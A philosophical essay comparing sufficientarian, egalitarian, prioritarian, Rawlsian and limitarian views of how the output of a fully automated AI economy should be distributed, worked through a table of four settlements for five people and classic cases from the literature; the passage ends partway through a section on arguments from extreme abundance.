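# Sufficiency or Equality: How the Gains of Transformative AI Should Be Distributed

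## What sufficiency and equality each require

Sufficiency and equality are rival ideals of distributive justice, the branch of political philosophy concerned with how a society ought to divide income, wealth and other goods among its members. Defenders of sufficiency want everyone to have enough, while defenders of equality also care how much more some people have than others.

Progress in artificial intelligence makes the choice between sufficiency and equality matter in practice. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The extreme case is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do essentially all the work people do. If AGI led to full automation, meaning that producing what people value no longer takes human labour, output could multiply while wages, which most households live on, lost their value. Income would then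 go to whoever owned the machines, unless the settlement (the lasting rules on who owns, earns and controls what) directed it elsewhere. One possible settlement gives everyone a floor, a guaranteed minimum of income, services or assets, and leaves the rest to the owners. With enough output, the floor could be generous by present standards and still cost the owners little. The question is whether justice requires anything more.

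### Four settlements for five people

To tell the principles apart, suppose five people live in one society and can choose among four settlements. A person with 80 has enough. A range limit, which caps the gap or ratio between the richest and the poorest, is set at 20 to 1.

| Settlement | What the five people have | Average | Richest to poorest | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 1 to 1 | 23.0 |
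| B | 120, 150, 200, 300, 50,000 | 10,154 | 417 to 1 | 31.6 |
| C | 50, 400, 400, 400, 400 | 330 | 8 to 1 | 27.9 |
| D | 120, 200, 400, 800, 2,400 | 784 | 20 to 1 | 30.5 |

The table assumes that nobody deserves to be better off than anybody else and that nobody has a prior claim to any of the goods. Parfit (1995) made the same assumption for his own cases in *Equality or Priority?* The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick rejected it. He held that most goods already belong to somebody, so we cannot judge whether a distribution is just until we know how each person came by their holdings. On his view, the fifth person in B might be entitled to all 50,000. Parfit's answer is that such entitlements may have force within an existing set of institutions, but the deeper question is which institutions to have. A settlement for a world after AGI raises that question.

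### Enough for everyone

Sufficientarianism is the view that what matters in distribution is that everyone has enough. Since an influential 2007 article by Paula Casal, philosophers have usually divided the view into separate theses, which *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism* (Timmer 2021) reviews. The positive thesis is that getting people up to a threshold has special moral weight. The negative thesis is that no further distributive principle applies once everyone has enough. Harry Frankfurt, whose 1987 essay started the modern debate, held both. He wrote that if everyone had enough, "it would be of no moral consequence whether some ...". *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (Shields 2012) proposed replacing the negative thesis with a shift thesis, on which the reasons to benefit people change at the threshold but do not disappear above it.

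Settlement C leaves one person at 50, so every sufficientarian has grounds to object to it. Everyone clears the threshold in A, B and D, and someone who accepts the negative thesis has no reason of distributive justice to prefer one of them. Preferring B requires a further principle, such as that a society should seek the highest average once everyone has reached the threshold. B's average is about thirteen times D's.

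*Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci, 2026) formalizes the idea with a rule that grades each person 1 if they have enough and 0 if they don't. One of the rule's three defining properties is separability, which means that nobody's grade depends on what anyone else has. Under this rule, A, B and D each score five out of five, and C scores four. Basili and colleagues also report that virtually all proponents of sufficiency accept the positive thesis, and a large part, but not all, accept the negative one. So we can't infer whether someone would object to B just from knowing that they are a sufficientarian.

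Timmer goes further, requiring a sufficientarian to hold only three things: that benefits in some ranges take priority over benefits in others, and not merely as a means to something else; that at least two of those ranges lie on the same scale; and that the lower range comes first. Any rule, including equality, may then govern distribution above the threshold. A critic could object that this definition counts people usually seen as opponents of sufficientarianism as sufficientarians, and Timmer accepts that it does. Still, the definition seems to put the disagreement in the right place, since hardly anyone in this debate opposes a floor and the dispute is about the negative thesis.

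Sufficientarians also differ over how much priority to give people below the threshold. If the priority is absolute, A is better than C, even though C quadruples what four people have and takes 50 from one. If the priority is heavy but not absolute, large enough gains above the threshold can make up for a shortfall below it, and C may be better.

### Equality, priority and the worst off

Egalitarianism is the view that inequality is objectionable in itself or for the relations it creates. Parfit distinguishes two versions of the first objection. Telic egalitarians think it bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. Deontic egalitarians think inequality is unjust because of how people produced it or failed to correct it. Someone who cared only about equality would choose A, although everyone has more in B and in D. Such a person also faces the levelling-down objection, that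 pulling the rich down would count as an improvement even if nobody gained. Most egalitarians therefore weigh equality against how well off people are overall. Parfit compares an outcome with everyone at 150 to one with half the people at 199 and half at 200. The second is slightly less equal but much better for everybody, and most egalitarians would choose it. An egalitarian of this kind can consistently prefer D to A, though Parfit acknowledges that they have no formula for harder cases.

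Relational egalitarianism, which Elizabeth Anderson set out in 1999, is the view that people should stand as equals, without domination or inferior status. A relational egalitarian cannot tell from the table alone which distributions are just. B is unjust if 50,000 lets the fifth person run the lives of the other four, and D would be unjust too if 2,400 were enough to do that.

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, whatever others have. Parfit compares it with altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. A common way to quantify this view is to add up the logarithms of what people have, so that each doubling counts the same, whoever gets it. B then ranks above D, by 31.6 to 30.5, because going from B to D gives the three people in the middle a combined 2.8 doublings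 but halves the fifth person's holding about 4.4 times.

That verdict depends on using the logarithm, which prioritarianism does not require. As Parfit notes, the view leaves open how much priority to give the worse off. Under the logarithm, doubling a person's level halves the importance of giving that person one more unit. If doubling the level quartered that importance instead, the best settlement would be the one with the smallest sum of the reciprocals of people's levels. That sum is 0.0175 for D and 0.0234 for B, so D would now rank above B.

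The result also depends on whether the table is in money or in units of benefit. Parfit's figures are units of benefit, chosen so that a step from 99 to 100 is worth as much to a person as a step from 9 to 10. If the table is in money, the logarithm may only describe how money becomes less useful as people get more of it. The sum is then an ordinary utilitarian total, and a prioritarian has to add further weight for the worse off, which helps D. If the table is in units of benefit, the logarithm does express priority and B wins, but then the fifth person's life goes more than four hundred times as well as the first person's, which is hard to picture.

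John Rawls's difference principle allows inequalities only if they work to the advantage of the worst off. The usual way to apply it is to make the worst-off position as good as possible. B and D tie on this test because the poorest person has 120 in each. Shields quotes the version Rawls called lexical, which breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on. The second person has 200 in D and 150 in B, so D wins. If the poorest person in B had 121, B would win however the rest was divided. But in the order Timmer describes, Rawls put equal basic liberties first, then equal opportunity, and only then the distribution of resources, which the difference principle governs. If the fortune in B endangered anyone's basic liberties, a follower of Rawls would reject B before comparing how much the worst off have.

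The difference principle also differs from sufficiency in how high it sets the floor. Gosseries (2011), in *Sufficientarianism*, points out that sufficientarians do not aim to make the position of the least well off as good as possible. The two aims may recommend much the same policy in a poor society, but if a society could give its poorest member 5,000, a sufficientarian may stop at 80.

### Limits at the top

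Limitarianism is the view that personal wealth should have an upper limit. Robeyns, in *Having Too Much*, an essay reprinted in 2023, holds that nobody may have more resources than a person needs to flourish fully. Her "riches line" is an absolute amount. Other limitarians prefer a limit relative to what others have, as Plato did when he proposed that nobody should own more than four times what the poorest own. Only A meets Plato's standard. A, C and D meet the looser limit of 20 to 1, and D has the highest average of the three.

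Absolute and relative limits have very different effects when an economy grows. An absolute limit of 10,000 rules out the fifth person's fortune of 50,000 in B, however much everyone else has. A limit of 20 to 1 allows that person to keep all of it once the poorest person has 2,500. A relative limit therefore gives the rich a reason to raise the holdings of the poorest. It does not replace a sufficiency floor, because C meets the limit with a ratio of only 8 to 1 and still leaves one person without enough.

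The kind of limit that suits a rich automated economy depends on why it has one. Robeyns first gave two reasons for a limit: surplus wealth could meet other people's urgent needs, and great fortunes threaten political equality. In B everyone is above the threshold, so the argument from urgent needs doesn't apply within that society, and the case for a limit rests on the political argument. Robeyns now agrees with her critics that this argument calls for a relative limit. In *The Limits of Limitarianism*, Robert Huseby doubts that limitarianism adds much to debates on distributive justice. Even if he is right, a range limit could be a sensible policy, provided that the worry about political equality is sound.

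Hickey (2023) argues in *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* that a sufficientarian can accept a limit, even though the negative thesis appears to forbid it. One of his replies is that the negative thesis applies only when everyone has enough, while Robeyns proposed limitarianism for a world in which many people do not. This reply works for the present world but not for B, where everyone has enough. His better reply is that sufficientarians should give up the strong form of the negative thesis and adopt something like the shift thesis, which leaves room for other principles above the threshold.

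Hickey also suggests that a floor already implies a ceiling of sorts. If ten people share 30 units and each is entitled to 2, nobody can have more than 12. The arithmetic is right, but the ceiling can be very high. With B's total of 50,770 and a floor of 80 for each of the five people, one person could still hold 50,450, so anyone who wants to rule out B needs a separate argument.

### Inequality as such and inequality's effects

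The open dispute is between B and D. The poorest person has 120 in both. The next three have 150, 200 and 300 in B and 200, 400 and 800 in D. The fifth has 47,600 less in D than in B, and the five together have 46,850 less.

Three people have more in D than in B, which is a reason to prefer D even for someone indifferent to inequality. In *When Does Equality Matter?*, Scanlon calls reasons of this kind humanitarian. The rich are relevant to them only as a source of funds. Egalitarian reasons are comparative, meaning that they are reasons to reduce the difference itself. The poorest person in the example has no humanitarian reason to prefer D, because that person has 120 either way. If that person has a complaint about B, it must concern what the others have.

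Such a complaint may be about inequality itself or about its effects, and Parfit devised a test to separate the two. In his Divided World, two halves of humanity do not know of each other's existence. In one version, half the people are at 100 and half at 200, and in the other everyone is at 140. Since neither half can envy, rule or humiliate the other, someone who prefers the second version cannot be relying on inequality's effects. That person must think inequality bad in itself or give priority to the worse off. We can apply the same test to B by imagining that the fifth person and the 50,000 are on an undiscovered continent. Anyone who then no longer thinks the settlement unjust to the four who remain was objecting to inequality's effects.

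Most of the objections Scanlon lists are to inequality's effects. Inequality can mark people as inferior. He cites Adam Smith's remark that in some societies the poor have to dress in a way that makes them ashamed to go out in public. This harm comes from relative position and depends on both the size of the gap and the prevailing social standard. Inequality can also give some people control over where others work, what they can buy and what they hear about their own society. And it can corrupt procedures, because children of rich families start ahead and the wealthy can more easily steer public discussion, win office and influence officeholders. The two worries people most often raise about vast fortunes, relative position and political power, are therefore both objections to effects.

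Another objection to sufficiency is that it ignores how a gap arises. In Scanlon's example, a city that owes all its residents paved streets wrongs the poor districts if it repaves the rich ones more often, even if it owes no one a particular standard of paving. A government that ran an AI medical service could commit the same wrong even if every patient were well above the threshold.

The classification changes what someone arguing about B has to show. People who think inequality is bad in itself need no statistics. People who object to its effects have to show that the effects occur, that they grow with the gap, and that easier remedies than closing the gap, such as strict rules on political money, would not prevent them. A defender of the negative thesis can consistently accept much of this by counting freedom from domination among the things everybody must have enough of.

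### What is distributed, and to whom

Robeyns observes that every theory of distributive justice has to specify both a metric, which is the good whose distribution matters, and a rule for distributing it. The table leaves the metric open, and after full automation the choice of metric could matter as much as the rule. A settlement could distribute income, such as a monthly payment; services, such as free medical care from AI systems; assets, such as shares in the companies that own the machines; or control of assets, through votes on what those companies and machines do.

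Two people with the same income can differ in how secure it is and who controls it. One might receive 120 a year that the machines' owner can stop at any time, while the other receives 120 a year from shares that nobody can take away. Scanlon, following the philosopher Philip Pettit, notes that people can object to being under someone's control even if that person never interferes. A floor measured in income would treat the two people alike, whereas a floor measured in secure assets or in control would not. If "enough" includes being able to appear in public without shame, the income a person needs may also rise with everyone else's, and B might fail the sufficiency test after all.

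Who counts is also an open question. Parfit observes that neither telic egalitarians nor prioritarians have a natural reason to limit their concern to one country, or even to the present generation. Deontic egalitarians often do limit it, because many of them think of justice as what the members of a community owe one another. He adds that because the largest gaps are between countries, an egalitarian who objects only to gaps at home may call for less global redistribution than a utilitarian would.

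Scanlon takes a position between these. He finds male life expectancy in Malawi (37.1 years in the figures he used) appalling, but doubts that the gap between it and the United States figure (74.2) is important. He does object to a smaller gap itself, the one within the United States between white men in the ten healthiest counties (76.4) and black men in the ten least healthy (61), because public agencies that owed both groups the same care appear to have given one of them less. In TED's *The 4 biggest reasons why inequality is bad for society*, he ties the difference to two relations. We have reason to care about everyone's welfare because we can help almost anyone. We also owe those who take part with us in a cooperative scheme a justification of its terms.

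Full automation would strain the idea of a cooperative scheme. On the narrowest contractarian views that Parfit describes, the fruits of cooperation belong in equal shares to those who help to produce them, and people who cannot contribute have no claim. His examples are children and people with severe disabilities. Once machines do the work, almost no one can contribute. A defender of equal shares among citizens would then need a basis other than contribution, most obviously common citizenship or common humanity. The choice has large consequences. If the few countries that own most of the machines each guarantee a floor only to their own citizens, each may satisfy sufficiency at home while the world as a whole looks like C, with most people comfortable and some at 50, or much worse.

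## Philosophical cases for and against caring only about a minimum

Philosophers argue about sufficiency mostly by inventing cases. In many of these cases somebody is starving, ill or in pain, and readers can easily mistake sympathy for that person for agreement with a general principle. Nobody in settlements B and D is in that position, so agreement about a case involving desperate people may not resolve the choice between them.

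### Frankfurt's scarce medicine

Frankfurt's 1987 essay, *Equality as a Moral Ideal*, contains the best-known example. Ten people will each die without at least five units of a medicine, and only forty units exist. Equal shares would give each person four units, and everyone would die. Giving five units each to eight people would save them, though the other two would die. No one can survive unless some people get more than others, and Frankfurt thought it would be grotesque to insist on equality.

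The case refutes the view that the medicine should be divided equally whatever the consequences, but few egalitarians hold that view. The two people who die under the unequal division would also have died under the equal one, so the unequal division is better for eight people and worse for nobody. An egalitarian who also cares how people fare will choose it, perhaps after drawing lots so that everyone has the same four-in-five chance of surviving. Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, argues that most of Frankfurt's arguments attack a straw man, because egalitarians readily grant that economic inequality as such is not what matters. The case doesn't support the negative thesis either, because nobody in it has more than enough, so it can't show that inequalities among people who do are harmless.

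Frankfurt also worried that comparing incomes distracts people from finding out what they need. In his view, that depends on what they care about, and how much others have is a standard that has nothing to do with their own lives. He therefore defined a person as having enough money if he is content, or could reasonably be content, "with having no more money than he has".

Ignoring what others have may be good advice for individuals, but it is a weaker guide for a legislature deciding who will own the machines. The legislature has to compare people's shares, because a share that goes to one person cannot go to another. The advice also assumes that what people need doesn't depend on what others have. This is false of positional goods, whose value to their holder depends on how much of them other people have.

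### Levelling down

Parfit illustrates the levelling-down objection with eyesight. If some people are blind, anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must accept that blinding everyone else would be an improvement in one way, even though it would help no blind person. Parfit knew that egalitarians would not recommend blinding anyone, but he objected that nothing about the change would be good.

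The objection applies to a range limit. Suppose a fire destroyed 47,600 of the fifth person's 50,000 in B. The ratio of richest to poorest would fall to 20 to 1, so B would meet the limit, and the other four people would have what they had before. Anyone who values a narrow range for its own sake has to count the fire as an improvement in one respect. Someone who wants the limit because the fortune gave its owner power over the other four has a better reply, because the fire benefits those four by freeing them from that power.

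Temkin defends the egalitarian by attacking a premise that he thinks gives the objection much of its force. The premise, which he calls the Slogan, is that one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect if it is not worse for anyone in any respect. He compares two outcomes in which saints are equally well off. In the first, vicious sinners fare better than the saints, and in the second, both groups get what they deserve. Most people judge the first outcome worse in at least one respect, although it is worse for nobody. If an outcome can be worse in this way because people don't get what they deserve, it might also be worse because it is unfair.

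I think Temkin's example is a good reason to doubt the Slogan, but it doesn't show that equality is one of the exceptions. Someone can believe that people should get what they deserve and still see nothing good about the fire. In any case, the levelling-down objection doesn't lead to sufficiency, because other views escape it too. Prioritarians never count a loss to the rich as a gain, and deontic egalitarians object to wrongdoing, not to the gap itself.

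### The rich and the super-rich

A defender of sufficiency therefore needs an argument against prioritarianism as well, and Crisp (2003) offers one. In his example, ten "Rich" people are at a welfare level of 80 and ten thousand "Super-rich" people are at 90. We can give fine wine to either group, which would raise each member's welfare by two units. Crisp finds it absurd to favour the Rich. He concludes that once people's lives are good enough, being worse off than somebody else gives them no priority. In his own theory, priority is decided by an impartial and compassionate spectator, who feels compassion only for people below a certain threshold and gives them absolute priority over everyone above it. Among those below, the spectator considers how badly off they are, how many there are and how much each would gain.

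The labels in this example probably mislead readers. Temkin suspects that readers picture an actor who earns $1 million a film and an actress who earns $20 million. Two such people may be equally well off, and then an egalitarian has no reason to favour either. Knight, in *Enough Is Too Much*, adds that readers picture the two groups in the present world, where extreme poverty makes it hard to feel that either is due any wine.

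Temkin imagines two daughters, Andrea and Becky, who are among the most fortunate people ever to have lived. Andrea is slightly better off in every way that matters, and by pure luck she also finds a $20 bill on every weekly walk, while Becky never finds one. Temkin writes that if he saw a bill on the path, he would cover it with his foot until Andrea had passed, so that Becky could have the pleasure of finding it. In Knight's version, the only two people in the world are at 999 and 1,000. He thinks we have slightly more reason to help the person at 999, and that this reason is harder to deny if she is one unit behind because someone, now dead, racially discriminated against her.

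Crisp answered a different example of Temkin's, about a man who brings misery on himself, by arguing that desert, not fairness, explains our hesitation to help him. That answer doesn't apply to the daughters, since Temkin stipulates that neither deserves her different fortune. Crisp also suspects that our concern for relative fairness comes from envy. Temkin replies that people condemn the gap between an ancient clan leader and his followers even though they know they live better than the leader did. Vandamme, in *Why not More Equality?*, points out that the motives for favoring sufficiency can also be questioned, because well-off people, including most professional philosophers, gain from a principle that leaves inequality at the top untouched.

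I find the wish to help Becky hard to dismiss, but it is weak. A reason strong enough to decide between two gestures that require no sacrifice, such as covering a banknote with one's foot, may be far too weak to justify taking a fortune.

Crisp has a stronger case against prioritarians. Ten people are in misery at level 1, and 15,000 are doing very well at level 98. We can raise each of the ten by 50 units, or give each of the 15,000 a chocolate worth one unit. Suppose the weight of a unit falls steadily from 100 at level 1 to 3 at level 98. The total weighted benefit is then 37,750 for helping the ten and 45,000 for giving out the chocolates. A prioritarian with these weights must give out the chocolates, while a sufficientarian need not.

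Widerquist (2010), in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, replies that isolated examples of this kind hide how trivial losses and benefits add up. If small benefits to the well off count for nothing while anyone is below the line, the well off must give up all of them. Rare diseases and hard-to-prevent accidents will always put somebody below the line, so all discretionary spending would go to harder and harder cases, and nobody could consume anything beyond the minimum. In Knight's example, replacing a shabby airport terminal would give ten million passengers a year shorter queues and pleasanter surroundings, but the building work would probably leave a handful of workers seriously injured. Knight thinks it is permissible to go ahead, and a strict sufficientarian would have trouble agreeing.

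### Headcounts and absolute priority

Some sufficientarians want as many people as possible to have enough. Suppose that enough is 100 units, one person has 99 and another has 1, and we can either raise the better-off person to 100 or the worse-off person to 99. These sufficientarians would help the better-off person, because one person would then have enough, whereas helping the other would leave both below the line. If every unit is an equal benefit, as Parfit (1997) stipulates in *Equality and Priority*, they would have us give a benefit of 1 to the better-off person rather than a benefit of 98 to someone who has almost nothing.

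Shields lists Frankfurt among the headcounters, who want as many people as possible to have enough. That view can look right in the medicine case, where a person needs five units to survive, so it makes sense to count how many people get five. Most of what makes a life go well has no such sharp cutoff. If "enough" is set at 100, a person at 99 is nearly as well off as a person at 100.

The usual reply is to change the aim. According to Knight, most present-day sufficientarians want people to have enough or as close to enough as possible. If they measure this by the total shortfall, lifting the better-off person leaves 99 units missing, while lifting the worse-off person leaves only 2. Crisp and Robert Huseby reach a similar conclusion by giving extra weight to the worse off below the line. Benbaji disagrees with that weighting in *The Doctrine of Sufficiency*, where he reads the doctrine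 as giving no priority to the worse off of two people below the line. Even on his reading, a gain of 98 could still justify helping the worse-off person because it is so much larger.

This reply seems to me to dispose of the headcount problem, but it leaves absolute priority in place. Knight's main target is the view that no benefit above the line, however large, can justify the smallest shortfall below it. With the line still at 100, he offers these choices:

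| What Knight varies | Strict sufficientarians must reject | And must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the benefit | One person at 200, one at 99 | Both at 100 |
| Number of people | Ten people at 200, one at 99 | All eleven at 100 |
| Desert | Hard-working "saints" at 200, idle or destructive "sinners" at 99 | Saints at 100, sinners at 200 |
| Distribution above the line | Two people at 200, one at 99 | One person at 300, two at 100 |

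The bottom row is Knight's own addition to the debate. Sufficientarians often say they can add equality as a further principle once everyone has enough. But in this case that principle never applies, because the single missing unit already determines the choice. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, roughly doubles from 0.13 to 0.27.

Huseby defends absolute priority because, he argues, many minor disappointments could otherwise outweigh one person's excruciating and lasting pain. Others have given up absolute priority. Benbaji, in *Sufficiency or Priority?*, asks only that people below the line receive "at least some priority", and Knight suggests a similar weighted view. If a unit below the line counts *w* times as much as a unit above it, the pair at 200 and 99 scores 100 + 199*w*, and the pair at 100 and 100 scores 200*w*. The equal pair scores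 higher whenever *w* is more than 100. Anyone who finds that result absurd has to choose a smaller weight and explain the choice, as a prioritarian has to explain how fast priority declines.

### Where the line falls

Casal found it strange that people could "suddenly plummet from having absolute priority to no priority whatsoever" on reaching a threshold. Timmer separates two worries about such thresholds. A critic may deny that any level of welfare or income matters this much. Or the critic may accept that some level does, but doubt that anyone can give good reasons for setting it at one point rather than slightly higher or lower.

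Timmer answers the denial by pointing out that other respected theories have the same feature. Rawls ranks basic liberties above opportunities, so people whose liberties are secure also lose their priority abruptly. As for the exact level, Timmer notes that day differs from night although no particular moment separates them. Some aims, such as freedom from deprivation, can also be met completely, so it adds nothing to call someone "extremely free" from deprivation. Timmer distinguishes the amount with which a person is content from the amount with which it is reasonable to be content. Since the line doesn't have to be a natural fact, he thinks a fair democratic procedure may settle the reasonable amount, even if the result is somewhat arbitrary.

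These replies work well for a floor. A monthly payment has to be some definite sum, and choosing 80 over 79 does little harm if the difference matters little. They work less well for the negative thesis, which makes that difference matter a great deal. The comparison with nightfall, which is gradual, suggests that people's claims should fade gradually too. The appeal to fair procedures raises a further difficulty, because the owners of the machines would have an interest in a low line if they could influence the vote. A society can set the line fairly only if its richest members don't control the procedure, which already requires a limit on inequality of power.

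### Indifference above the line

Casal's best-known case is a hospital that already gives every patient enough medicine, food and comfort. It then receives a donation of spare rooms for visitors, delicious meals and the best of world cinema, and its administrators arbitrarily give all of it to a few patients. This seems unfair, yet on the negative thesis nobody has a complaint. *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism* quotes her general objection that Frankfurt never establishes that "it does not matter how unequally additional resources are distributed". Farrelly (2007) reports in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* that Casal concludes that principles of sufficiency can supplement principles of equality and priority but cannot replace them.

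Some sufficientarians defend indifference to inequality above the threshold as reasonable. David Axelsen and Lasse Nielsen set the threshold at freedom from duress in the central areas of life and find it plausible that distribution beyond that point raises no issue of justice. Philipp Kanschik observes that indifference as a matter of justice is compatible with progressive taxation, which a state may have other reasons to adopt.

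In 2010 Huseby tied having enough to being content, and noted that contentment is harder to achieve when many others are much better off. This gives sufficientarians who accept his account some reason to object to large gaps. In 2020, as Hickey recounts, he separated the negative thesis from the ordinary threshold. The thesis now applies only above a second level, which may be much higher, and inequalities between the two levels can still be unjust. This deals with the hospital example if the patients are below the higher level. But the higher Huseby sets that level, the fewer inequalities his negative thesis permits, and it permits none if nobody ever reaches that level.

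It may also matter who did the distributing in Casal's case. The hospital's administrators had a duty to all their patients and broke it by favouring some. Many people would object less if the donor had instead sent gifts to a few patients who were friends. If so, the objection to the hospital resembles Scanlon's complaint about the city that paves its rich districts more often. A government that handed out shares in the machines to a favoured few would be in the hospital's position. The case is less clear for a government whose laws merely let a few people accumulate those shares. I lean towards thinking the same objection applies, since the state also imposes property law on all its citizens, but a follower of Nozick would disagree.

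### Whether the shift thesis still differs from priority

Shields meets Casal's objection by dropping the negative thesis. In his fuller wording, which Vandamme quotes from a 2016 book, once people have enough "there is a discontinuity in the rate of change" of the weight of our reasons to benefit them further. Let *w*(*x*) be the weight of our reason to give one more unit to a person at level *x*. A prioritarian requires *w* to fall as *x* rises, while Shields requires the rate of that fall to change abruptly at the threshold.

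One person can satisfy both requirements. Suppose the weight *w* starts at 100, falls by 1 with each unit up to a threshold of 80, and then falls by 0.01 with each further unit. The weight is 20 at the threshold and 10.8 at a level of 1,000. The curve bends at 80, as Shields requires, and keeps falling over this whole range, as Parfit's definition requires. Parfit's definition allows the bend, although Shields notes that prioritarians usually think priority declines at a continuous rate, and the functions they tend to use, such as logarithms and square roots, are smooth.

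The shift thesis still differs from prioritarianism in two ways. A shift theorist has to explain why the curve bends where it does, by naming some interest that people have fully satisfied at the threshold, such as an interest in living free from deprivation. A prioritarian who drew the same curve would not have to explain this and, on Timmer's definition, could not treat the ranges on either side of the threshold as different in themselves. The shift thesis also leaves open which principle applies above the threshold. Shields allows a utilitarian one, on which *w* stays constant instead of continuing to fall, and no prioritarian can accept that.

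Neither difference helps with the choice between B and D, because everyone in both is already above the threshold and the ranking depends entirely on the principle that applies there. A shift theorist who is a utilitarian above the threshold will choose B for its larger total, at least if the table is in units of benefit. One who applies the lexical version of Rawls's difference principle will choose D. Shields doesn't say which principle to adopt. Vandamme calls this agnosticism about inequality above the threshold and distinguishes it from Frankfurt's indifference, since an agnostic has not declared such inequality just.

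### Standing as equals

Relational egalitarians object to inequality for reasons that do not depend on how much anyone lacks. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Anderson argued that egalitarians should aim to end oppression and create a community of equals, rather than compensate people for bad luck. She would therefore guarantee every citizen what they need to function as a human being, as a participant in cooperative production and as a citizen of a democracy, however imprudently they have lived. This is a floor, but she defends it for egalitarian reasons. Full automation would make the second of these hard to guarantee, because most people would no longer take part in production and would need another source of social standing.

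*Equality's Demands Are Reasonable* contrasts this outlook with a welfarist egalitarianism that aims at good lives, fairly distributed. In the example of the daughters, a welfarist has some reason to help Becky find the banknote. A relational egalitarian has none if the sisters already treat each other as equals, but would object strongly if Andrea's luck let her give Becky orders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that norms of equal condition may either stand alone or derive from a more basic equality of status. Relational egalitarians derive them from equality of status.

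The wrongs on Scanlon's list, such as inferior status, control by others and unfair treatment by institutions, can occur at any level of income. A person with 10,000 times today's average income can still be controlled by a firm that runs every machine they depend on, and more income would not necessarily help.

A weakness of the relational case is that it doesn't specify how large a gap between rich and poor is acceptable. A larger gap might be acceptable in a country that kept wealth from influencing politics, news and hiring.

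Sufficientarians can also try to use this argument themselves. Axelsen and Nielsen point out that having much less than others may leave a person with too little freedom in absolute terms, which makes the inequality itself an insufficiency. I think this concedes most of what the egalitarian wanted. Suppose people are free from domination only when nobody has more than fifty times as much as they do. A guarantee of enough freedom would then amount to a range limit of 50 to 1. The two sides could vote for the same law, though they would still disagree about why the limit matters.

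### A floor joined to a ceiling

Robeyns's argument from unmet urgent needs supports a ceiling without appealing to equality. She claims that money above her riches line adds nothing to its owner's flourishing, but could help other people a great deal in three situations: extreme poverty, serious disadvantage short of that, and collective problems, such as climate change, that governments could tackle with more funds. She argues that nobody can therefore reasonably reject a principle that puts the money to those uses.

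Few people will accept that the surplus is worth nothing, but the argument needs only the weaker premise that the money does far more good elsewhere. Prioritarians and utilitarians can make that version of the argument too, however, and neither needs a ceiling. If the purpose is to raise funds, the best tax is the one that raises the most, and a tax that takes everything above a line may raise less than a lower rate would. Robeyns's other argument, about political equality, does not have this problem.

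Hickey thinks that sufficientarians would gain from adopting a ceiling, because it would let them object to some inequalities above the floor without objecting to all of them. In his example, a gap between incomes of $60,000 and $65,000 may not matter, while a gap between $15,000, just above the floor, and $1,000,000 does. A ceiling also helps to identify who must pay for the floor, which sufficientarians tend to leave vague. He argues that a second threshold adds little to their burden, since they already defend one against the charge of arbitrariness. I am less sure about that, because the reasons for thinking that people must be able to eat and get medical treatment don't establish where wealth becomes excessive, so the ceiling needs its own defence.

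Other philosophers place several thresholds on one scale. Huseby uses two, and Benbaji assigns different weights to benefits in different ranges. People's claims then weaken in stages, so they drop less sharply at any single threshold. But adding thresholds also brings the view closer to prioritarianism, on which claims weaken gradually as people become better off, and makes it harder to say what any particular threshold is for.

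### When everyone is above the line

Suppose that after full automation the poorest person has 10,000, on the scale where 80 is enough, and the richest has ten million. The medicine case, the headcount problem and the dispute over absolute priority no longer apply, because each requires somebody with too little. Most of Robeyns's argument from unmet needs no longer applies either, but the part about collective problems could, since those problems could still need funding when everyone is rich.

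The practical reasons for focusing on sufficiency also no longer hold. Vandamme suggests that some philosophers focus on it because deprivation is urgent, or because sufficiency is more achievable than equality. He warns that they may wrongly expect never to face the question of inequality above the sufficiency threshold, because they think reaching it will take centuries. Rapid automation could raise the question sooner, and someone agnostic about inequality above the threshold would then have no answer.

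Prioritarian reasons still apply. With logarithmic weights, a unit for someone at 10,000 counts for only 1/125 as much as a unit for someone at 80, but still a thousand times as much as a unit for the person with ten million. The case for moving wealth from the richest to the poorest is therefore as one-sided as before, but less is at stake, so other considerations, such as liberty or the cost of enforcing a tax, could more easily outweigh it. The reason to favour Becky, which was slight to begin with, also survives. If Crisp is right that priority ends when life is good enough, neither reason has any force.

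The objections of Casal, Anderson and Scanlon do not weaken as the poorest get richer. Favouritism by a public body is as unfair among the rich as among the poor, and one person's control over another depends on the gap in their wealth and on what the extra wealth can buy. These seem to me the strongest grounds for rejecting B. The levelling-down objection has little force against them, because narrowing the gap would benefit the people who had been subordinated. But they rest on claims about how wealth works in practice, which hypothetical cases cannot establish.

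A defender of B must also define "enough" carefully. If the line is a level of income, a rich automated economy could raise everyone above it. If it is a level of welfare, as it is for Crisp and Huseby, people with incurable illnesses or unbearable grief may stay below it whatever their incomes. The negative thesis would then not protect the richest person, because it applies only when everyone has enough. Under absolute priority, that person's entire surplus would be owed to anyone below the line whom it could help, even if only by funding research into a cure.

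## Arguments from extreme abundance

Many people who expect AI to multiply output conclude that inequality will then hardly matter. Their argument depends on a distinction between satiable and scope-sensitive wants. Limited resources can fully meet a satiable want, such as the want for food, medical care or a comfortable home. People with a scope-sensitive want, such as the want for as many happy beings as possible to exist, can achieve about twice as much with twice the resources, however much they already have.

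As the economy grows, meeting satiable wants takes a smaller share of output. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn 2018) uses the example of a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, this would have cost about $304 trillion a year, more than twice world output on any measure. If output grew to $6 quadrillion, the same income would cost 5% of it. That growth would take about six doublings, or two centuries at the pace of the past century, when output per person doubled every 35 years. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that once machines match human intelligence, output could double every year or even every month. Ten doublings beyond $6 quadrillion would reduce the cost of the income to 0.005% of output.

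Growth does much less to satisfy scope-sensitive wants. Someone with a billionth of all resources can achieve about a billionth of what all those resources could achieve, however large the total becomes.

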